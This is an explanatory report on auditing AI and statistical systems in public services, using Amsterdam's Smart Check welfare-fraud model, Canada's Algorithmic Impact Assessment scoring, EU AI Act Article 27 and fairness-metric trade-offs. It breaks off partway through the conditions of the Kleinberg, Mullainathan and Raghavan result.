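# Impact audits of AI systems in public services: discrimination, human override and documented safety measures

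## What an impact audit is and what it examines

Governments use statistical models and AI to help identify people and decide whom to investigate, pay, hire or assist. An impact audit checks how such a system affects people and their rights. The auditor measures the system's effects and its safeguards against stated criteria, using evidence beyond what the system's operator says. The methods come from finance, social science and environmental regulation.

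In 2023 Amsterdam piloted a model called Smart Check on people who applied for welfare benefits. The model calculated a risk score for each application from 15 pieces of information, including details of housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The city flagged applications that scored above 0.56 and sent them to an investigator. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model's code, writes in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* that a flag did not mean refusal. But the investigator could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home.

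Officials still made the decision. According to the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one enforcement official checks whether a flagged application deserves investigation, a colleague then investigates and gives advice, and an official from the income department grants or rejects the benefit.

The EU's AI Act, as presented on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines the provider as the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority. Amsterdam was both provider and deployer. When a public body buys its system from a company, an auditor needs to hear from both, because the provider knows how it built the model and the deployer knows what its officials do with the scores.

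### The four outcomes of a flag

A decision to flag or not flag an applicant can be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows approximate numbers for each outcome per 100 Dutch applicants for the first version of Smart Check, calculated from the rates that Lighthouse Reports published.

| | Application did warrant investigation | Application did not warrant investigation |
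|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | True positive: 21 | False positive: 14 |
| **Not flagged** | False negative: 26 | True negative: 39 |

The false positives are people who are investigated needlessly. The false negatives cost the government money, and Amsterdam argued that they also hurt applicants, who may run up debts by receiving money they must later repay. In a system that allocates help, such as one that picks patients for extra care, the false negatives usually suffer most.

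Almost half of the applicants in the table warranted investigation, far more than the roughly 7 percent of beneficiaries whom the city's own staff used to flag. The figures probably come from the data on which the city trained and tested the model, more than half of which carried the label "investigation worthy". A live system would produce a very different table. In Amsterdam, case workers judged which applicants "did warrant investigation", and the city admitted that its labelling left room for subjective interpretation. The bottom row is even harder to fill in for a system in daily use, because staff can't know whether unflagged cases warranted investigation unless they investigate a sample of them.

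### Direct and indirect discrimination

An auditor looks for discrimination by filling in the same table separately for men and women, or for citizens and foreigners, and comparing the results. The law restricts treating people differently based on protected characteristics, such as sex, age, disability and ethnic origin.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, as a model would if it gave applicants a worse score for being women. Indirect discrimination is harder to spot. It occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the body applying the rule cannot sufficiently justify it. Smart Check's 15 inputs did not include an applicant's gender or racial background, but its designers knew that other inputs could act as proxies by carrying much of the same information. Address and housing details could do this in any city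 where groups live in different districts. When Amsterdam tested the first version, the model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

Leaving a trait out of a system's inputs is weak evidence that the system is fair. A gap between groups does not prove unlawful discrimination, because the deployer may have a sufficient justification for it. Different ways of measuring the gap can also give contradictory results.

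### Three questions that depend on one another

An impact audit of a public system examines whether the system is fair to the groups it affects, whether a person can overrule it, and whether the safeguards the operator has documented exist in practice. The usual examples of why such audits are needed are the Dutch childcare benefits affair and Australia's Robodebt scheme, both of which ended in public inquiries.

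The answers to these questions depend heavily on each other, which is a reason not to give each one to a different specialist. In the register, Amsterdam states that there is "meaningful human intervention" before any decision. It adds that staff receive training, and work instructions against automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. Auditors call these controls, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or correct a harm. To find out whether they worked, an auditor has to count overrides, the decisions in which an official departs from the system's output and the departure takes effect. The auditor would need to know how many flagged applications the first official sent back without an investigation, how often income staff referred an application that the model had passed, as the procedure allowed, and whether the officials were right in these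 cases. If officials confirmed nearly every flag, their intervention would be a formality. The register entry contains no counts of overrides.

Evidence about overrides also helps auditors assess fairness. If officials dismissed a third of all flags, they might have dismissed mostly the mistaken flags against migrants, making the final decisions fairer than the model. They might equally have given the benefit of the doubt only to Dutch applicants. Auditors cannot distinguish these cases using the model's error rates alone.

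An auditor who read only this register entry would get the main facts wrong. The city says there that the advantages of Smart Check include more equal treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics and fewer unnecessary investigations. The city had adjusted the model before the pilot to remove its bias against migrants, but Lighthouse Reports found that in the pilot it wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men and now erred more against Dutch applicants than against others. Investigations mostly increased. The city shelved the project in November 2023. The entry, last edited in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still includes the old claims. The register also dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. None of this suggests bad faith, since the city had tested its model before the pilot, disclosed its code when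 asked and stopped when the results disappointed.

These three questions arguably take the system's purpose for granted. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) makes this case with an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for additional care. The algorithm predicted future costs, and because less money had gone to Black patients than to white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that an audit should also ask who chose the objective and who can contest the result. That seems right, though researchers exposed this flaw by comparing groups, which is an ordinary audit method. They compared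 how ill patients were, whereas an auditor who accepted the operator's target would have compared how well the algorithm predicted spending.

### Who audits, and what they can see

Much of the literature sorts audits into first-party, second-party and third-party. A first-party audit is always one that an organisation performs on itself, but definitions of the other two differ. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a second-party auditor as the other party to a contract, such as a public body that checks a product it is buying, or someone whom that party hires. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) uses the term for contractors of the developer, and *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) extends it to a different team in the same organisation. Asking who pays the auditor and what the auditor can see is therefore safer than relying on the label.

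Internal auditors are employees of the provider or the deployer. They can see nearly everything, including training data and intermediate versions of a model. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) points out that companies often protect these from outsiders as trade secrets. But internal auditors are less independent than external ones. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) raises the concern that in-house auditors at a public agency may overlook the same problems as the team they review. Managers can also suppress their findings. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook did this to its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

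Commissioned auditors are outside firms that the provider or deployer pays. The contract determines what they can see, which may be a great deal, but the client can influence the scope of the audit and what is made public. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a hiring-software company that bought an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, and the conflicting accounts that followed. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) lists possible remedies, including a ban on selling the client other services, legal liability for false assurance, and letting the government select the auditor.

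Fully independent auditors have no contract with the organisation they examine. A regulator may have legal powers to demand documents and data. Journalists, academics and civil society groups usually have no such powers and must work from a system's inputs and outputs, so their studies are known as black box audits. These studies have produced important findings, though some writers would not call them audits because they lack formal access. Raji and colleagues note that the US government's regular tests of facial recognition had failed to measure differences between demographic groups until Gender Shades, a study by outside researchers, tested commercial face-analysis products.

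Lighthouse Reports' access was somewhere in between. It obtained Smart Check's code and documentation through a public records request. In other investigations, it had fought for more than a year to get similar material. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests for the city to run and received totals for eight demographic groupings. They had to trust the city, which could in principle have sent false numbers. They saw no sign of that, but the city failed to reproduce some of its own earlier results.

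How much access auditors need is still an open research question. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) proposes to measure whether, and at what rate, more data or computing power could make up for an auditor's inability to look inside a model. Other industries grant access more readily. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in fields from finance to nursing homes and found that all of them gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information.

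### Audits and the assessments that come before them

Before using a system, the deployer writes an impact assessment, a structured forecast of whom the system will affect, what could go wrong and what the deployer will do about it. An audit compares the system's behaviour with a stated expectation, often after deployment, when there are real cases to examine. It should end in a finding, such as pass or fail, that others can act on. *Assessing the Assessment* (Sloane and Moss, 2023) treats the two as complementary. This fits the Amsterdam case, where the city had done several assessments and still needed the pilot to discover the new bias.

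In practice, the term is used more loosely. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that "audit" in a law may mean either a self-assessment or a rigorous independent review. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, identifies four practices that people call "algorithm audits" or "algorithmic impact assessments": narrow tests for bias, broad inspections by regulators, risk assessments before a system is used, and evaluations of its effects on a population afterwards.

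Two legal procedures are also easily confused with an impact audit. The first is the AI Act's conformity assessment, in which the provider checks whether a high-risk product meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this is done through internal control, with no outside body involved, for seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses, all except biometrics. The assessment doesn't show how officials in a particular benefits office will use the product. The second procedure, the fundamental rights impact assessment that the Act will require of public deployers, comes closer to covering that use.

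The data protection impact assessment comes from European privacy law. *Article 35 Data protection impact assessment* requires the organisation in charge of personal data to carry one out before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It overlaps with the wider impact assessment, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act let a deployer copy relevant parts of one into the other (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

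### From environmental review to the AI Now proposal

The idea of writing down consequences before acting is much older than AI. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to evaluate how a proposed action would affect the "quality of the human environment" and to publish the result as an environmental impact statement. Privacy, data protection and human rights assessments followed the same pattern.

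In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research centre then at New York University, adapted the impact assessment for public agencies. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed starting the process before an agency acquires a system, while it can still decide not to. The agency would first publish its definition of an "automated decision system", so that the public could see what it was leaving out. It would then disclose the systems it has or plans to get, assess their likely effects on different communities, and set out how outside researchers could examine each system once it was running, for instance within six months. The public could comment, and anyone who thought the assessment inadequate could go to an oversight body or to court. The agency would repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years.

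Much of this was a response to a recent case in New Orleans, where the data company Palantir had given the police its analytics platform free of charge, making the deal less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. Reisman and colleagues therefore wanted assessments to cover every system, however the agency acquired it. They also wanted vendors to waive trade secrecy over test results. They considered data protection impact assessments too closed because the public does not see them and they have no built-in review by outside researchers.

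They acknowledged that environmental assessments, the model they were borrowing, can fail. In Corpus Christi, Texas, an assessment for a highway did not foresee that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement. They also warned that in-house auditors could become beholden to their clients, while outside auditors would bear the burden of unpaid work, so they suggested public funding for an independent oversight office similar to an inspector general.

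Canada took up the recommendation in a directive that has been in force since April 2020. Its scheme centres on an online questionnaire, which the government body responsible for a system completes itself and which sets further requirements according to the level of risk. Raji and colleagues observed that by 2022 most versions of the algorithmic impact assessment left the work to the organisation being assessed.

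## What an impact assessment must contain

Canada publishes both the questions and the scoring rules of its impact assessment, so anyone can work out the result of a given set of answers. The May 2026 version of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about a system's risks and 41 about mitigation, the steps officials have taken to reduce those risks. It is published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central department that sets administrative rules for the rest of the federal government. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act instead requires public deployers to describe six things, without scoring them.

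Canadian federal departments must complete the questionnaire for any system that makes an administrative decision about someone or helps an official make one. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes cases in which an officer makes the final decision. A model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, which only picked applications for officials to examine, would therefore probably need an assessment.

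Departments answer the questions twice, first at the start of the design phase, when the plans are easy to change, and again shortly before launch, to confirm that the answers fit the system the developers built. They must publish the second version.

### The questions in Canada's tool

The questionnaire starts with the reasons for automating. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives that year's revised wording. Officials must state which public needs the system will address, what trade-offs they have considered between the public's interests and the programme's objectives, whether they considered a process without automation, and what would happen if the system were not deployed. The listed answers to this last question are all losses, such as slower service, higher costs or missed targets, so an official who thinks little would change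 has to choose "other".

Later questions cover much of what an auditor would want to know about the model. Officials report whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether it is hard to explain, and whether it will keep learning while in use. They also state whether it uses protected characteristics and whether they have checked other variables for proxies. Before launch, they report whether they have compared the system's performance across groups, for example by age, race or gender. If they found a difference, they must state whether it is justified and whether they have dealt with its further effects.

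Officials rate the decision's possible effects on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests on a four-step scale from "little to no impact" to "very high impact", and explain each rating in writing. They also use four-step scales to rate how reversible the effects are and how long they could last.

Only one of these scales is directly about error. On it, officials rate how serious it would be for people to be "wrongfully included or overlooked" by the system. This single rating covers both false positives and false negatives, although the two often hurt different people, and it does not show that the department considered either one.

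### How the answers become an impact level

The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation answers to a separate score of at most 77. A department deducts 15 percent from its raw score only if it earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points (62 or more). The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: up to 25 percent is Level I (little or no impact), 26 to 50 percent is Level II (moderate), 51 to 75 percent is Level III (high), and above 75 percent is Level IV (very high).

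Suppose a department plans a model that flags benefit claims for investigation. The table below shows the official maximum scores alongside invented scores for this example.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Example score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 32 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 29 |
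| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 95 |

A raw score of 95 is 56.2 percent of the maximum, which puts the model at Level III. If the department earns 60 mitigation points, or 78 percent, it gets no deduction and the model stays at Level III. With two more points, the department passes the threshold and the score falls to 80.75, or 47.8 percent. The model then becomes a Level II system, which, unlike a Level III system, may make decisions without an official's direct involvement.

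The mitigation deduction lowers a system's level only if its raw score is just above a boundary, and never by more than one level. It moves a system from Level II to Level I if the raw score is between about 44 and 49, from Level III to Level II between about 87 and 99, and from Level IV to Level III between about 129 and 149. A system with a raw score of 110 stays at Level III whether the department earns no mitigation points or all 77.

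A department can also pass the threshold without consulting anyone, because consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 points and the other 67 make up 87 percent of the total.

The instructions for missing information are harder to defend. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells officials to select the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for safeguards it isn't sure about, but for risk questions it means that unknown risks are scored as low. If the department in the example did not know the answers behind 11 of its 95 points, its raw score would drop to 84, or 49.7 percent, and the model would again be at Level II. Some questions, including the one on bias in the training data, have an "unsure" option, and officials who choose it must explain why they are unsure.

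### What each level requires

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets out the duties for each level. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, better testing and stronger accountability of senior officials among the improvements. The table summarises the main duties. Its row on peer review follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other rows follow its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024), a draft of the amendments, so the adopted wording may differ in places.

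| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two independent reports |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check its quality and can override it | As Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | As Level I | Notice also directs people to the published explanation | As Level III |
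| Explanation | General explanation on a public website | Also an individual explanation with every refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The 2023 version of the directive required much less at Level I, with no notice and no specific approval. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helped staff prioritise benefit claims, completed under an earlier version of the tool, show a raw score of 30 and an impact level of 1. The entries for peer review, analysis of effects on different population groups, and notice are all "None".

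The 2024 draft also added a duty to document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and to use these records to find and correct problems. Amsterdam's register entry lacked this information. Without these records, an auditor has to reconstruct the number of overrides from case files, which may not be possible.

Peer review is the main outside check on the questionnaire answers. Reviewers first compare the answers with the available evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that would require an updated assessment, they should wait for the department to address them before continuing. They then examine the data, the model, fairness, privacy and security, but they don't have to reproduce the system's outputs. The department must publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch.

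The department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although the guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest. A more basic weakness is that Level I systems need no peer review, so a department that underestimates a system's risks can avoid the review that would have caught the mistake.

### The six elements of Article 27

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies and from private companies that provide public services. It also requires one from lenders that score people's creditworthiness and insurers that price life and health policies. Except in critical infrastructure, the duty applies to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The deployer must complete the assessment before first using the system.

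*Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the six required elements. Smart Check, which Amsterdam abandoned before the Act existed, can illustrate them.

- The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose. In Amsterdam, this would have been the route from the application and its score to the final decision.
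- It states for how long and how often it intends to use the system. "Every new application during a three-month pilot" would be an adequate answer, and "as needed" would not.
- It identifies the categories of people and groups that the use is likely to affect in the specific context. Besides applicants, this could include their partners and children, who are also at home when an investigator visits.
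- It sets out the specific risks of harm to those groups, taking into account what the provider has disclosed about the system. A needless demand for bank statements is a specific harm. "Possible bias" is too vague for anyone to act on.
- It describes how it will put human oversight into practice, following the provider's instructions for use.
- It states what it will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints.

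The fourth element depends on the third. A deployer that never identified women as a group at risk would have had no reason to consider that the model might wrongly flag them more often, as Smart Check did in the pilot.

Article 27 leaves out several things that appear in the Canadian questionnaire. The deployer does not have to consider alternatives or justify using a system at all. It does not have to consult anyone either, although the recitals, the explanatory part of the Act, suggest that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Article 27 also sets no level of harm at which the deployer must abandon its plan. A deployer that describes a severe harm, an oversight procedure and a complaints desk has arguably complied with Article 27, although equality law or data protection law may still forbid the use.

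Another weakness is that, in similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider carried out. The justification for the duty in the recitals is that deployers know best how they will use a system and whom it will affect, and a provider's assessment can't contain that knowledge. If ten municipalities buy the same fraud model and all reuse the provider's assessment, an auditor should check whether any of them examined its own staffing, population and appeals procedure.

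### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the fundamental rights impact assessment relates to the data protection impact assessment. Under the original text, if a deployer had already met one of its obligations through the data protection assessment, the fundamental rights assessment was to "complement" that document. The new text lets the deployer cross-reference the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or include them directly.

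Reusing material from a data protection assessment saves work and may improve the result, because that assessment must examine whether processing personal data is necessary and proportionate, which Article 27 does not require. Copying the relevant passage is better for outsiders than cross-referencing it, because anyone who obtains the fundamental rights assessment can then read the passage. A cross-reference may lead to a document that the public cannot see. Reisman and colleagues objected to data protection assessments in 2018 partly for this reason.

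The deployer must send its results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. It must use a template from the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI. The law as amended in July 2026 still requires the AI Office to develop this template but sets no deadline. The amendment also requires the template to include space for deployers to add the new cross-references.

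Article 27 does not require the deployer to publish the full assessment. Under Annex VIII of the Act, public deployers enter a summary of the findings in an EU database. The parts of the database covering uses such as policing and migration are closed to the public. The 2026 regulation clarifies that equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request documents through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. An auditor without legal powers may have access only to the summary.

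The duty in Article 27 begins on 2 December 2027, although guides to the Act give different dates. Under the amended Article 113, Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III apply from that day to the uses listed in Annex III. Article 27 is in Section 3 and concerns only those uses. Annex III covers stand-alone systems; for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the three sections apply from 2 August 2028.

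The Act will generally cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must in any case comply by 2 August 2030. It is not obvious how this deadline applies to Article 27, because the article ties the duty to assess a system to its first use, which has already happened for older systems. The sensible reading is that public bodies must have an assessment for these systems by the 2030 deadline, since otherwise a benefits office that introduces a model in November 2027 could run it indefinitely without one.

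### What other governments add

Australian federal agencies must apply the government's 12-section impact assessment tool to in-scope uses of AI by 15 December 2026. Officials first rate the inherent risks of the planned use, and must complete the full assessment if they rate any risk above "low". Much of the rest of the tool follows Australia's AI ethics principles, which include fairness, privacy and contestability, meaning that people can challenge the use or outcome of a system.

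The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, which researchers at Utrecht University wrote for the interior ministry in 2021, puts the most weight on reasoned discussion. Managers, lawyers, data scientists and others involved in a project first discuss why the organisation wants an algorithm, which data and what kind of algorithm it will use, and what staff will do with the output. They then identify the fundamental rights at stake and how seriously the algorithm would interfere with them. Finally, they ask whether it would achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the aim justifies the interference. In 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives passed a motion calling for such assessments to be compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them, though a motion does not itself create a legal duty.

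HUDERIA is an assessment method from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. The Council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 as guidance, so nobody is legally bound to use it. Assessors analyse the system's context, involve the people it may affect, rate each potential harm by its scale, scope, reversibility and probability, and draw up a mitigation plan. Involving affected people is a separate stage in HUDERIA, whereas in Canada a department earns a few points for doing so.

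South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before the government imposes fines. Its "high-impact" category includes AI systems that public bodies use for decisions that affect citizens. Businesses that supply such AI must manage its risks, explain its results where technically possible and provide for human supervision. They are only required to make an effort to assess its impact on people's fundamental rights. But public bodies must give priority to products that have undergone an assessment, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to carry one out.

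In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies until April 2026 to apply minimum practices to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people. The agency's impact assessment must cover the expected benefits, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk in writing. Agencies that cannot comply must stop using the system, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver.

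The American memorandum is less detailed than the Dutch method on what a fundamental right is and when the state may interfere with it, but much clearer about who has to sign and what happens if the agency does not do the work. This clarity is probably more useful to an auditor, because a missing signature is much easier to establish than a poor argument about proportionality.

### Scores or written reasons

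Governments disagree about whether an assessment should produce a score or a reasoned argument. Scores take little work to produce, and a central office can use them to compare hundreds of systems and decide which to examine first. They also make it harder for a department to argue that a duty doesn't apply, since a project that scores 56 percent needs a human decision-maker whatever its managers say. Because Canada publishes its maximum scores, outsiders can test the method for flaws.

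A serious flaw in adding up points is that many harmless answers can outweigh a terrible one. In the Canadian tool, the 20 questions on impact are worth 52 points in total, slightly less than the questions on data. A system that gets the worst possible score in both the impact and decision areas, and no points anywhere else, has a raw score of 60, or 36 percent. This puts it at Level II, where it may decide without direct human involvement even though the department has rated its effects as very high and irreversible.

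Any real system would score some points in the other areas, for example if it handles personal data. But the system in this example would need 27 more points from the questions about the project, technology and data to reach Level III. A simple formula that a department developed in-house and can easily explain earns few points for its technology, even though it can cause wrongful debts as large as those caused by a complex system.

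Assessors who reason from rights can avoid this problem, because they can decide that no benefit elsewhere makes up for one severe harm. But the quality of the assessment depends on who writes it. Two teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same system, and a team that wants its project to go ahead can usually find a way to justify it. This kind of assessment also takes a lot of skilled staff time, which a small municipality may not have.

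The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes how Canadian officials have repeatedly revised the tool's criteria and scoring method. They had good reasons to improve it, but the revisions weaken the case for scores, because scores from different versions are not directly comparable. The claims system with 30 points might well get a different score today.

A government could combine the two methods by sorting its systems by score but placing any system with a harm rated both very high and irreversible at Level III or IV, regardless of its total. It could then require written reasons for every system at those levels. This would keep most of the cost savings, since few systems would need the longer assessment, and it would remove the worst effect of adding up points.

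### A list of contents

None of these instruments covers everything an auditor will later need, so the following list draws on all of them and goes beyond what any one requires.

1. The purpose and the alternatives. The deployer should state the problem in terms it can measure, and compare the system with a simpler rule, with more staff and with not using a system at all. Amsterdam's aims were measurable, so the city could see that its pilot had failed.

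2. The legal basis. The assessment should name the law that allows the body to make this decision, to use these data and to let a system do part of the work. Canadian departments must consult their lawyers at the concept stage, before they develop or buy anything. After a purchase, there is much more pressure to find that the law permits it.

3. The affected groups. These include relatives, people whom the system will not cover, and people who may not apply for a benefit because they fear an investigation. The deployer should record whom it consulted and what it changed as a result.

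4. The costs of errors. The deployer should describe false positives and false negatives separately, with the people who bear each kind of error, the harm to them and the time it takes to undo. It should also estimate the numbers. A false positive rate of 5 percent sounds low, but among 20,000 honest applicants it means 1,000 needless investigations.

5. A plan for testing fairness. The deployer should choose the groups, the measures, the sample size and the largest acceptable gap before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to pick the measure on which the system does best. In the EU, the 2026 regulation allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias if other data will not do. Other parties may not have access to those data, so outside auditors may have to design tests for the deployer to run, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam.

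6. The arrangements for overrides. The assessment should state who can depart from the system's output, how much time and information they have, and how they record it. It should also state what an override costs the official. If staff have to write a justification when they disagree with the system and can confirm its output with one click, many will click.

7. The controls and their owners. For every risk, the deployer should name the control, the official responsible for it and the evidence it will leave behind. "We monitor for bias" gives an auditor nothing to check. "The head of the income department signs a report on error rates by group every quarter" tells the auditor which reports to request and whom to interview if they do not exist.

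8. Redress. People need to know that a system played a part in a decision, why the decision went against them, and how to challenge it. The Canadian draft of 2024 adds that these options must be timely, effective and easy to use. The deployer should also plan how it will find everyone else affected by an error that one successful complaint reveals, because most people never complain.

9. Publication. The deployer should publish the assessment before launch, give a reason for anything it withholds, and copy in passages from other documents that the public cannot read. It should date every claim and correct those that turn out to be wrong, which Amsterdam failed to do in its register.

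10. The triggers for review and shutdown. Under Article 27, a deployer updates its assessment when it "considers" that something has changed, which leaves the decision to the people with the most to lose from a bad answer. A number is better. The deployer could commit to suspending the system if it wrongly flags one group 20 percent more often than another for two months in a row, and name the official who will switch it off. It also needs a way to work without the system, because an office that has dismissed the staff who used to decide cases by hand can no longer afford to turn it off.

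## What fairness measures can and cannot show

A deployer that promises to test its system for fairness has to choose which measures to use, because the same flags can look fair on one measure and very unfair on another. When two groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of them actually have the property the system looks for, at least one common measure will almost always show a gap, even if the model is good.

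### Four rates and a ratio

The common measures all come from each group's counts of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). In the table, N is the number of people in the group.

| Measure | Formula | Who would complain about it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / N | Anyone in a group that the agency picks out more often |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | An honest claimant who is more likely to face investigation than honest claimants in another group |
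| False discovery rate (FDR) | FP / (FP + TP) | Someone under investigation, if flags in their group are more often mistaken |
| False positive share | FP / N | A community that has more needless investigations per head |
| Rate ratio | One group's rate / the comparison group's rate | Any of these people, to show how large the gap is |

An error rate depends heavily on its denominator. Of every 100 Dutch applicants in the Smart Check table, about 14 were false positives. This is a false positive share of 14 percent, a false positive rate of 26 percent (14 of the 53 who did not warrant investigation) and a false discovery rate of 40 percent (14 of the 35 flags). All three figures are correct, so readers learn very little from an "error rate" in a press release that omits the denominator.

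For a system that allocates help, the auditor would compare false negative rates, FN / (FN + TP).

### Why the measures conflict

Three quantities determine a group's false positive rate. The base rate, p, is the share of the group that broke the rules. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of these rule-breakers whom the system flags. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flags that are correct, which equals 1 minus the false discovery rate.

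In a group of N people, pN broke the rules, and the system correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV mistaken ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing this by the number of honest people, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to show that two groups with the same PPV but different base rates cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates. Suppose an agency screens two groups of 1,000 claimants, and 20 percent of Group A and 10 percent of Group B broke the rules. The system catches 60 percent of the rule-breakers in each group, and half of its flags in each group are correct.

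| | Group A | Group B | Ratio (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breakers | 200 | 100 | |
| Correct flags | 120 | 60 | |
| Mistaken flags | 120 | 60 | |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 1.0 |
| False discovery rate | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Flag rate | 24% | 12% | 2.0 |
| False positive share | 12% | 6% | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% | 2.25 |

The agency's flags are equally reliable for both groups, but an honest person in Group A is more than twice as likely to face a needless investigation as an honest person in the other group.

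The agency could equalise the false positive rates, but only by giving up something else. If it lowered Group A's rate to 6.7 percent and kept half of the flags in that group correct, it would catch 53 of the group's 200 rule-breakers instead of 120. If it raised Group B's rate to 15 percent without catching any more rule-breakers, it would investigate another 75 honest people, and 69 percent of the flags in that group would be wrong.

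This conflict was behind a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The newsroom ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims held. The recorded reoffending rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

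With those base rates, equal reliability and equal true positive rates would produce a false positive ratio of about 1.6. The actual ratio was higher because COMPAS also rated a larger share of Black reoffenders than white reoffenders as high-risk. The base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable but do not account for all of it.

Chouldechova calculated that matching the false positive rates while keeping the ratings equally reliable would mean rating about 70 percent of Black reoffenders as low risk. She suggested that it may sometimes be better to let reliability differ a little between groups, because even a small difference allows many more combinations of error rates. One way is to use a different cut-off for each group, but that may itself be direct discrimination.

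### The proof for risk scores, and its exceptions

Avoiding cut-offs does not solve the problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, using three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that among people with a score of 30 percent, 30 percent truly have the property.
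- People without the property have the same average score, x, in both groups.
- People with the property have the same average score, y, in both groups.

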